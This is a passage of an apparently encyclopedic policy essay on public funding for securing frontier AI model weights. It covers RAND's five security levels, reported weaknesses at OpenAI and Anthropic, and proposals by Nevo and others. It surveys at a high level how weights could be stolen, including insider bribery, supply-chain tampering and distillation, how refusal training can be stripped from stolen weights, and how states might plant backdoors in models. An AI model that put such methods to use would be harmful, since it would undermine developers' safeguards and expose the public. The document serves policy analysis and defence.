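# Public Funding for Security at Frontier AI Developers

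## What has to be protected and how well it is protected now

Public funding for security at frontier AI developers is government help, in money or in kind, with the cost of protecting the most capable AI models against theft and tampering. A frontier developer is a company building models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. Only a handful of companies fit that description, most of them American. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are mentioned most often. Governments worry most about state attackers, meaning intelligence services, military units and groups working for them. Some people think no private company can defend itself against them alone, and that government should therefore pay for better protection. Others would make the companies pay, or would let each company decide how much security it needs. The debate is mainly about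 protecting the models' weights.

### Model weights

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, computers run the function on enormous amounts of text and other data, changing the weights slightly each time, until the output becomes useful. The trained weights contain whatever the model has learned about subjects such as programming and chemistry.

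A model's weights are stored as files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual yardstick in this debate, comes from RAND, an American research institute that does much work on national security. It puts the weights of leading models at terabytes, and a few terabytes fit on a portable drive. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. The copy gives the same answers as the original, so a thief has a working model without learning how to build one, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to learn how to build the engine.

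The thief also avoids most of the cost of developing the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to have a finished model process a thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word on average). Newer models have since overtaken those two, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. According to RAND, the thief also needs enough computing power to run the model and needs to know its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. A skilled thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

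Theft also removes most of the developer's safeguards, because most of them are separate from the weights. Customers normally use a model over the internet, while the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can filter what passes between them, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Anthropic (2026) lists four such layers on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for matching precautions to a model's dangers: controls on who gets access, filters that check questions and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone gets past the other three. None of these apply to a copy that a thief runs on other machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training, but anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

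Anthropic's products show how much depends on the filters. In the summer of 2026, the company sold Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only. Its tests had shown Mythos 5 to be a large step up in offensive hacking. The two models have identical weights, as a security blogger noted in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Fable 5 has more filters. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

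AI companies have to protect more than their model weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). ai.rud.is reports that the following month, contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including one that Anthropic had not released to the public. The key worked for about two weeks, and Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning about it. Neither incident exposed any weights. The contractors could query the models only while the key worked, whereas a thief with the weights could keep using the model indefinitely. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

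RAND still had practical reasons for concentrating on weights. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them can carry it out of the building in their head. Much training data comes from public sources. Weights are bulky, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot, and very few people need to read them in full to do their jobs. They are the most valuable thing the company has and one of the easier things to guard. RAND left out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because this reasoning doesn't apply to them, but it does cover models that customers never see. One example is "Model 2", a stronger model that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 and had no plans to release, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

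### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people from national security agencies, the security industry and the AI companies to work out what protecting weights would take. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then defined a security level for each class as the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class and every weaker one.

| Level | What it should stop | Who that includes |
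|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups spending moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies, and the top states in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
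| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations a leading state cares about most |

RAND worded the definitions cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers specified for its level. The wording for SL5 is even weaker, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most operations by the attackers at that level.

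The gap between SL3 and the two levels above it is what matters for public funding, and the possible routes of attack help explain it. RAND listed 38 routes in nine families and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. Four families are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code through software flaws, obtaining logins, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and poorly guarded copy. A fifth covers methods specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four go well beyond what most companies think of as cybersecurity: eavesdropping on equipment or getting into networks with no outside connection; physical entry, up to an armed break-in; tampering through suppliers; and bribing or extorting people or planting job candidates.

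These routes are largely independent. Strong software security does not stop an attacker from bribing a technician, and RAND warned that extra spending against one family of routes does not make up for a gap in another. Its experts judged that eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for every attacker up to the SL3 class but open to states. A company that has spent years defending itself against criminals may never have considered those eight.

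An intelligence service that has already built its hacking tools can use them on one more target for little extra money, so the market price of such a tool is a poor guide to what an attack would cost a state. State budgets for cyber operations are also large. RAND cited at least $3.7 billion in the US Defense Department's 2020 budget and estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. It also listed organisations that had suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so the absence of a publicly known theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

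At SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few central places, on machines used for nothing else. Staff work with the weights through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Automated systems look for odd behaviour, and people review the logs. The company runs a programme to detect disloyal employees, plants decoys to catch intruders, and pays an elite outside team to attack it. At least two independent layers of defence must stand between an intruder and the weights, because RAND assumes at this level that the attacker already has some access nobody expected. RAND also included the US government's standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers. Most of these measures would be familiar to staff at a well-run bank.

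Under SL5, the company would keep all weights, except the copies serving customers, on a network with no connection to the outside world, in rooms where everyone, including senior staff, works under supervision. It would write its own software and build its own hardware, or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers, and it would verify key components mathematically. It would shield machines against attackers who read secrets from stray signals or from the timing of a calculation. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material would get personal protection. The company would have eight independent layers of defence instead of two, and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most closely held Top Secret material. When security conflicted with keeping the service running, the company would generally put security first.

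A company that makes its money by answering questions over the internet will find that last condition hard to accept. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It thought some of the necessary equipment still had to be developed, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. That need is the starting point of the case for public involvement, though the help could be expertise or money. RAND also observed that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

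RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND described its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, not a compliance regime, and did not say which level any company ought to reach. Saying that a company "is at SL3" is therefore an expert's judgement, and another expert might place the same company somewhat higher or lower.

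### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. The fullest retelling is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser,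 said the companies' spending on security did not match their own warnings about risk. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Both are reasons not to rely on the exact rating. Many SL3 measures, such as who may approve access to the weights or how the company monitors its staff, are hard to judge from outside. A reviewer working from public documents could easily miss existing controls, which would make the rating too low, or miss weaknesses, which would make it too high.

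Anthropic had already acknowledged, however, that its protection against states is limited. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic account of the dangers its models pose and its precautions against them, with an appendix on the security of model weights. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its current standard, ASL-3, to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets that higher bar.

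In the same appendix Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its networks, approval by two people for access to weights, a ban on running any software it has not approved, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Six of the ten have caveats, but these are blacked out in the public version, which does not identify the six. Anthropic expects security to get harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and because it thinks models are improving faster than defences. It also reasons that closing off each legitimate or semi-legitimate way to use a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive.

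The press paid too little attention to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state is behind them, and defined them as people who have access to the systems that process weights or can request it. Those employees are the best placed to steal the weights. RAND names insiders in its definition of SL3 and makes reducing the risk from them a key goal of that level. Anthropic's written standard therefore requires less than SL3 on this point, which is consistent with the phrase "just below" in the newspaper's account. Anthropic's actual controls may go further than the standard requires, and two-person approval for access to weights is partly a defence against insiders.

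*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a forum post by an outsider, argues that Anthropic probably fails to keep even the narrower promise, which is to withstand corporate espionage. It reasons that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations with very capable engineers, and that the policy's exemption for state-backed attackers doesn't clearly cover them. The post relies on a reading of the policy and offers no evidence of an actual breach, but it does show how much a company can leave open to interpretation when it writes its own standard.

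The evidence for OpenAI's rating is weaker. It consists of the newspaper's unnamed sources, Rosen's judgement, and the opinion of a competitor, Anthropic, that no frontier developer meets the higher bar. OpenAI is unlikely to be far ahead, given RAND's view that the top level was out of reach for everybody, but that is an inference.

Anthropic has a public list of goals that includes "moonshot" research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had started these projects. It has also said that the goals are not hard commitments, so it could slow down or stop if money ran short or competitors pulled ahead.

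### External harm and the forms of public money

A company has good commercial reasons to guard its weights, since a thief could undercut it or erase its lead. But part of the damage from a theft would fall on other people, and the company has little reason to count this external harm. If a hostile state used a stolen model to break into hospitals, for example, the hospitals and their patients would bear the loss, and little of it would appear in the developer's accounts. RAND similarly observed that letting each organisation set its own security standard is reasonable when only its own money is at stake, but becomes a problem when its security has broad consequences for society.

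External harm gives a reason to think that companies left to themselves will buy too little security, but it does not show that taxpayers should make up the difference. A government could instead impose a mandate, which would legally require companies to reach a set level of security at their own expense. It could also offer conditional support, giving a contract, loan or lease of land only to companies that meet its security requirements.

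If the state does pay, it is practising industrial policy, which is government action to shape what particular industries make, where, and on what terms. Subsidies for chip factories are a familiar example. The money can take several forms:

- Cash: the government gives a grant or a cheap loan towards security work, such as research on new protective hardware.
- Tax relief: the company subtracts some of its security spending from its tax bill, so the treasury bears part of the cost.
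- Contract payments: the government buys the company's services at a price that covers the security it demands.
- Free services: public agencies share intelligence about attackers, help to vet staff or test the company's defences without charge.
- State-built facilities: the government puts up a secure data centre or other site and lets the company use it.

A company can claim a tax break for whatever it chooses to label as security, while a contract lets the government specify what it wants and check that it got it. Free government intelligence may be very valuable to a company that could not buy it at any price. With any of these forms of support, some of the money may go on protection the company would have bought anyway.

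The dispute over public funding involves three questions. Should a company's customers and shareholders or the public pay for security beyond what the company would choose for itself? How should the money or the obligation reach the company? And how much security should anyone pay for? Economists' standard answer to the last question is the social optimum, the level at which one more dollar spent on security prevents exactly one more dollar of expected harm to everyone, including the company. Finding that level for model weights would require estimating how much each further step of protection costs and how much harm it prevents.

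## The case for public funding

Advocates of public funding accept that AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their models, but think those reasons are too weak to produce enough security. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, made this case in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ladish (2024) guessed that ordinary incentives might take companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to take any to SL5. If he is right, the dispute over public funding is about the top one or two levels of RAND's scale.

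Advocates give four reasons why the public should help with those steps: most of the harm from a theft falls outside the company, a company that spends on security when its rivals do not loses ground to them, defence against foreign states is normally the government's job, and only a government can provide some of what that defence requires. People often treat these as one argument, but some support a legal duty or free advice better than they support public spending.

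### Harm to outsiders, and competition

The most detailed plan comes from Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of model weights. Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress think tank, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives two reasons why the market will not produce enough security.

One argument for public funding is that a security breach can harm people outside the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control or sabotage a model, and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. This problem is probably worse for tampering than for theft, because a company whose weights are stolen loses at least some of its lead over competitors.

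Nevo supported this with the companies' published plans. When he wrote, Google DeepMind intended to reach only SL2, the level for opportunistic attacks, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. The plans do show low ambition, but the reason may not be that others would bear the harm. A company might also aim low because it doubts that anyone can reach SL5, or because it does not yet think its models are dangerous enough to need it.

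A mandate could address external harm as well as a subsidy could. In the textbook case, a factory pollutes a river, and most people would make the factory pay for the cleanup. Advocates of public funding can reply that an AI company is different, because a foreign thief does the harm and the company is one of the victims. But the company chose to build technology worth stealing, and it keeps the revenue. External harm alone is therefore no reason to use taxpayers' money rather than the company's.

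Nevo's other reason is that American AI companies are racing each other, and one that spends heavily on security while the rest do not will fall behind. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take five years. He said his cost estimate was not well calibrated. It also dates from February 2024, and AI companies' budgets are much larger now. If much of the cost is fixed, the share would now be smaller.

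Suppose, using invented figures, that two equal companies have $30 billion each and SL5 costs $10 billion. If only one pays, it has $20 billion left for building models while its rival has $30 billion. If both pay, they have $20 billion each and neither gains on the other. Each company might be willing to pay if the other did, but neither wants to go first. A law that binds both would solve this without public money, so competition is at least as good an argument for a mandate as for a subsidy.

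A subsidy would also solve only part of the problem. Staff who may see the weights only under supervision in a closed room will work more slowly, even if the government pays for the room. Public money has a clearer advantage over a mandate when some competitors are not subject to the law. If a US mandate consumed a third of every American developer's budget, Chinese developers would gain on all of them. That argument is reasonable, but Nevo's is about American companies competing with each other.

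### Defence against foreign states

The third argument is that the government should help pay for defense against foreign intelligence services. A country does not expect a steelworks to buy its own anti-aircraft missiles. An intelligence service also has resources that no company can match, courts can do little to it, and its quarrel is usually with the country more than with the company.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) applied this to AI developers. He thinks it is futile to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state, and he compares the leading developers to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and put high-risk ones under something close to military rules, with government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff,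 and classification of the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. In return, the government would treat security spending as a "strategic co-investment" and strengthen the companies financially through federal partnerships.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published by the legal and policy site Just Security on 30 November, similarly argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". In a separate report, RAND extends the point beyond weights to algorithmic insights, the methods that make training more efficient. RAND estimates that these improvements are worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power every year, and regards protecting them as a matter of national security as well as commercial interest.

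The argument gets stronger as AI becomes more important to governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that AI would become the first priority of every intelligence agency in the world. Developers would then face the operations that SL5 is meant to stop. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), also observed in CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the US national security agencies now depend on AI infrastructure they do not own. Sabotage of a commercial model could disrupt their work directly, so the government has the same reason as any other customer to pay for better protection through its contracts.

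But governments have usually let companies bear the losses from foreign hacking. *America's Endangered AI* (Heiding and Inglis, 2026) cites a catalogue by researchers at Harvard and Berkeley of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. American Superconductor, for instance, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value after a Chinese company stole its software for controlling wind turbines. If governments have a duty to defend companies against other states, they have applied it much more narrowly to computer networks than to physical borders.

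Heiding and Inglis agree that the government must intervene, but they mostly want it to make rules. They propose a single binding set of minimum controls covering weight storage, training systems and insider access. To qualify for federal contracts and export privileges, companies would also need to have several people approve access to sensitive data. Companies that comply would face less legal liability, to offset the cost. People can therefore agree that defence against states is the government's responsibility and still disagree about who should pay.

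A natural compromise would be for the company to pay for protection against criminals and for the state to pay for the additional protection needed to stop other states. On RAND's scale, the boundary seems to fall just above SL3. Actual security controls are harder to divide, because a rule that two people must approve access to the weights hinders both a disgruntled employee and a foreign spy. A company that could draw on public money would be tempted to describe such a rule as protection against spies. Still, this argument comes closest to justifying public payment, because it gives a reason the public might owe the company something.

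### What only a government can supply

Ladish thinks many of the best defenders work for companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, while the best attackers work for governments. Without attackers to test its defences, a company has no good way of knowing whether it has reached SL5. It can hire professional testers to break in, but Ladish considers state hackers much better than the best of them. The law also forbids commercial testers to use some of the methods a real intelligence service would use, such as threatening employees or tampering with a supplier's software.

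Employment law also limits how far a company can investigate job candidates, whereas governments have long experience of screening people and catching spies. Ladish adds physical force to the list, because good network security does not help if armed intruders can take the hard drives from a data centre.

Secret intelligence is the clearest example, because an agency may know which developer a foreign service is targeting, and how, before the developer notices anything. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges in a blog post on preparing for advanced AI that some of this intelligence is too sensitive to share, because sharing it would reveal how the agency got it. Agencies could still pass on what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. CSET wants information to flow both ways, since companies also see attacks that may be new to the government.

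This argument is the hardest of the four to dispute, because it concerns help that only the government can provide. That help is also almost entirely additional, since the company could not have bought it elsewhere. The government could still charge for some of it. Charging for a warning would be perverse, because once an agency has detected an attack, telling the victim costs little more. But elite hackers who are testing a company's defences cannot work on a military network at the same time, so the government could reasonably bill for their time, much as drug regulators charge companies for reviewing new medicines.

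A monopoly on some inputs doesn't make the government good at security in general. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers took 22 million records from the federal government's personnel agency and stole many of the plans for the F-35 by starting with the fighter's less secure contractors. He therefore argues for a partnership in which public agencies add what the companies lack. He admits he has no clear plan for it, and he worries about giving a government exclusive control of such a powerful technology.

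### Nevo's sprint

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year plan in which the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, would coordinate work by about a dozen agencies. He thinks each part is worth doing even if the rest never happens.

A leading developer can depend on billions of lines of code, any of which may contain a flaw. The NSA would work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, to develop better techniques for auditing that code and share them with AI companies and the largest cloud providers. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does. It already has a programme for translating code from C, an old language in which certain dangerous errors are easy to make, into Rust, a safer one.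 DARPA would also put more into formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and try to make it usable by organisations without specialists.

The government already has technology that stops people from tampering with hardware or reading its stray signals, but it has been reluctant to share some of it. Nevo wants agencies to license or release more of it, and to use existing small-business grants to adapt it to commercial chips and servers. Under this proposal, CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would maintain laboratories where specialists attack AI hardware. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund new designs well beyond the first laboratory demonstration. The Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping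 routes where someone might tamper with them. Depending on what it found, the government might approve certain suppliers, stockpile critical parts or invest in making them domestically.

**Staff.** CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would design background checks for people with access to sensitive systems. This might require changes to employment law, and Nevo sees the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. CISA and CAISI would help companies restrict access to weights. The few employees who could undermine security on their own might eventually need personal protection.

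Nevo thinks a data centre that can resist a leading state's top-priority operations is unlikely to exist without government support. CAISI and the Defense and Energy Departments would first study whether one is feasible. Defense or Energy would then build small prototypes that could run trained models but not train them. The government would use these to test the equipment, do sensitive work, and house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

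**Testing and intelligence.** Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion, deception and real employees' credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The intelligence agencies would also collect information about threats to AI systems and speed up security clearances so that key people in the industry could receive it.

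Very little of this money would go directly to developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Most would go to research programmes, technology firms and construction, and the developers would receive tools, warnings, tests and secure places to run their models. That makes it harder for a developer to spend public money on things it would have bought anyway.

The case for public funding is strongest for research. Once somebody has designed tamper-resistant hardware for AI, every developer can use the design, so each would prefer that a rival had funded it. A mandate is a poor substitute, because the law cannot sensibly require a company to install equipment that does not yet exist. The case is weaker for the full-scale data centres, which would have identifiable users who could pay rent. Nevo does not say how much they should pay, and if the rent were below cost, the government would be subsidising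 their computing as well as their security. Nevo is also clear about who would own the buildings, but not about who would own the new designs and software, or what rights the government would have over a company's model while it ran on a government site.

### Developing the tools before deciding to use them

Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 in advance and deploy them only if AI becomes important enough to need them. He calls this optionality, and he does not ask every developer to move to SL5 now. His main reason is the lead time. He writes that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting these systems from other states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. CSET independently says that even developing the option to secure some model weights against states could take years, because it is hard to protect a model that large numbers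 of untrusted people are using.

Developing the tools would not in itself slow anyone's work on AI, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become could agree on this first step.

Suppose, for illustration, that the research costs $3 billion, deployment costs $40 billion, and there is a one-in-four chance that deployment will be necessary. Doing both now costs $43 billion. Doing the research now and deploying only if necessary costs $13 billion on average ($3 billion plus a quarter of $40 billion). The government could also wait until the need arose, but the country would then be exposed for years while the researchers caught up. Early research wastes $3 billion in the three cases out of four where it isn't needed and avoids those years of exposure in the fourth, so it is worth the money if the exposure would do more than $9 billion of harm.

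The optionality argument depends on somebody recognising the right moment to act, and acting late cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. Nevo's emergency shelters have this problem, because if a model's importance becomes clear only after training, the model has already spent weeks or months on ordinary machines. He also leaves open whether companies would eventually adopt the tools voluntarily, for a reward or under a legal duty. His own argument about competition implies that few would adopt the expensive ones voluntarily, so optionality postpones the choice between paying companies to adopt those tools and legally requiring it.

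The option argument also fits some parts of the plan better than others. Research, feasibility studies and prototypes cost little compared with what they make possible. Most of the money for a full-scale data centre is spent before it hosts any models, so building one is closer to using the option than to buying it. Nevo's sequence allows for this by putting construction after the prototypes.

The moment for deployment may already have come. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), which drew on *New York Times* reporting, the NSA was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos by August 2026. It was using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A model with those uses seems strategically important. If the moment has come,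 models will be exposed during the years of preparation that Nevo wanted to finish in advance.

### Money or services

Most other proposals involve less public money than Nevo's, and several involve almost none. CSET describes its measures as relatively light-touch and low-cost. It wants agencies to share intelligence and good practice, and DARPA and its counterpart in the intelligence community to fund applied research. One example is research into more secure interfaces between a model and its users, which could produce open-source designs for any company to adopt.

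*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, calls for government services, including classified threat briefings, voluntary guidelines and a lead agency to give developers tailored support, as the Energy Department does for electricity companies. The article focuses on models that companies use internally before release, and warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about them than American officials do. *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, recommends that public agencies and companies write security protocols for AI data centres together, and that the agencies help verify that companies follow them.

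| Proposal | Public money for security | Services | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Research, prototypes and government-owned data centres | Attack tests, intelligence, help with vetting and code audits | Fix critical weaknesses; others possible later |
| Ladish | Likely, in a form he leaves open | Attack tests, vetting, physical protection | Some mandatory effort |
| Arnold | Co-investment through federal partnerships | Federal vetting and clearances | Military-grade rules for high-risk models |
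| CSET | Applied research | Intelligence and good practice | None specific to security |
| The Cipher Brief | None specified | Briefings, guidelines, tailored support | Possible rules for models kept abroad |
| CNAS | Technical research | Joint protocols and verification | Conditions on exports of advanced chips |
| Heiding and Inglis | Mainly rewards through federal purchasing | Clearances, priority access to federal help | Binding minimum controls |

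Feldman and colleagues address their eight measures to the president. This matters for the choice between money and services, because a president can tell agencies to use their existing staff and budgets to share intelligence or test a company's defences. New spending on the scale of Nevo's data centres would need Congress.

### What the NSA is doing now

The US government has already adopted much of the services half of this agenda. In June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the NSA's director, the intelligence chief and the heads of the Defense and Energy Departments 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, data-centre security, joint research that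 companies cannot do alone, and technical support like the kind the government gives its military suppliers.

That is close to Nevo's list, but Trump's memorandum comes without a budget, so agencies can use only the money Congress appropriates. The memorandum also calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities, but these are meant to give the national security agencies enough computing power, while the facilities Nevo proposes would also protect the companies' own models.

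On 8 December 2026 the NSA confirmed that it was working with AI companies and said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said the collaboration would keep American technology secure while companies developed it "at full speed". The published accounts of the statement do not detail the help or mention any payments.

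The NSA was also defending itself when it announced the programme. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on the use of AI in cryptography research, the study of codes and how to break them. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the possible rules included security clearances for sensitive work, limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result. AI companies had reportedly paused research in the field under pressure from the agency. The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology but, as DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) notes, did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

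The NSA has other interests in these companies. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One. Under an executive order from June, its director decides which new models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for the government's voluntary tests before release. A company that lets the NSA attack its systems is therefore showing its weak points to an agency that is also a customer and helps to run the testing of its unreleased models. If Reuters is right, the agency may also soon restrict some of the company's research.

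## The case for making developers pay

Supporting the NSA's threat briefings is consistent with thinking that AI companies should pay for their own security. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her remark does not rule out public help, but it places the responsibility on the companies.

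There are also good reasons to leave the cost of security with developers. Some are about fairness, and others are about how companies behave when they expect someone else to pay.

### Whoever creates the risk

Many people will think AI companies should pay because they chose to build something worth stealing. Economists would add that a company paying for its own security looks for cheaper ways to be safe. It can keep fewer copies of the weights, run its most dangerous model in two data centres instead of twenty, or hold the model back until protection gets cheaper. If the government pays, the company has less reason to do any of this.

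Suppose, to use invented figures, that a new model would earn its developer $5 billion but cost $6 billion to protect properly. A developer that has to pay for the protection will wait, but if the government pays, the developer will go ahead, and taxpayers will have spent $6 billion to protect something worth $5 billion.

The calculation changes if the model has benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as medical discoveries that other companies build on. If those benefits are worth more than $1 billion, the country gains from having the model, and a subsidy might be the way to get it. Military advantage is a less convincing example because a government that wants it can pay for it as a customer.

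The companies also have money. A RAND study of how to get developers to adopt stronger security, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), observes that many of them have the resources and expertise to improve without government help. That is a good reason to think SL3 doesn't need a subsidy. The argument is weaker for SL5, whose cost is very uncertain. A rich company may also refuse to spend while its rivals spend nothing.

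### What companies do with a subsidy

Suppose a company would spend $2 billion a year on security without public funding, and the government gives it $1 billion for security. The company could raise its spending to $3 billion, or it could keep spending $2 billion, half of it now public money, and use the $1 billion it saved to train models. In the second case the grant has no additionality, meaning it buys no security the company would not have bought anyway. An auditor might not notice, because the company did spend the grant on guards and encryption.

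Tax relief can have the same problem. If a 25 per cent tax credit leads this company to raise its spending from $2 billion to $2.3 billion, the treasury gives up $575 million for $300 million of extra security. The government could require the company to maintain its previous spending, but in an industry growing this fast, last year's budget is a poor guide to what the company would have spent this year.

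The objection is strongest for ordinary security, which companies have commercial reasons to buy, and much weaker for SL5. A grant for research on tamper-resistant hardware can hardly replace a company's own spending if the company was not going to fund that research. For this reason, Nevo's plan mostly avoids the problem.

Companies may also put off spending on security if they expect government help later. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else will bear part of the cost. A developer that expects the government to open a secure data centre in three years has less reason to build its own now. Merely discussing a subsidy could therefore make security worse for a while.

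But a developer still has a reason to be careful while it waits for public funding, because the government cannot get stolen weights back and the developer would lose at least part of its lead. The government could also pay only for protection above a certain level, say SL3, and only for companies that had reached that level with their own money. A company that delayed its own spending would then not qualify.

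Public money could also entrench the few companies that get it. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a CNAS paper, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) warn that if any AI provider becomes too big to fail, the government may lose some of its power to protect national security. They are writing about market structure in general, but a security subsidy could add to the problem. Officials would find it hard to punish a company for carelessness if the state had built the data centre that ran its models and the armed forces depended on those models.

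Mandates can entrench companies too. Mitch and colleagues note that strict standards favour large firms, because small ones find it harder to pay for compliance. Publicly funded research and open-source security tools would help small developers as well as large ones, so entrenchment is a better argument against giving money or buildings to particular companies than against public funding in general.

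### The record of voluntary promises

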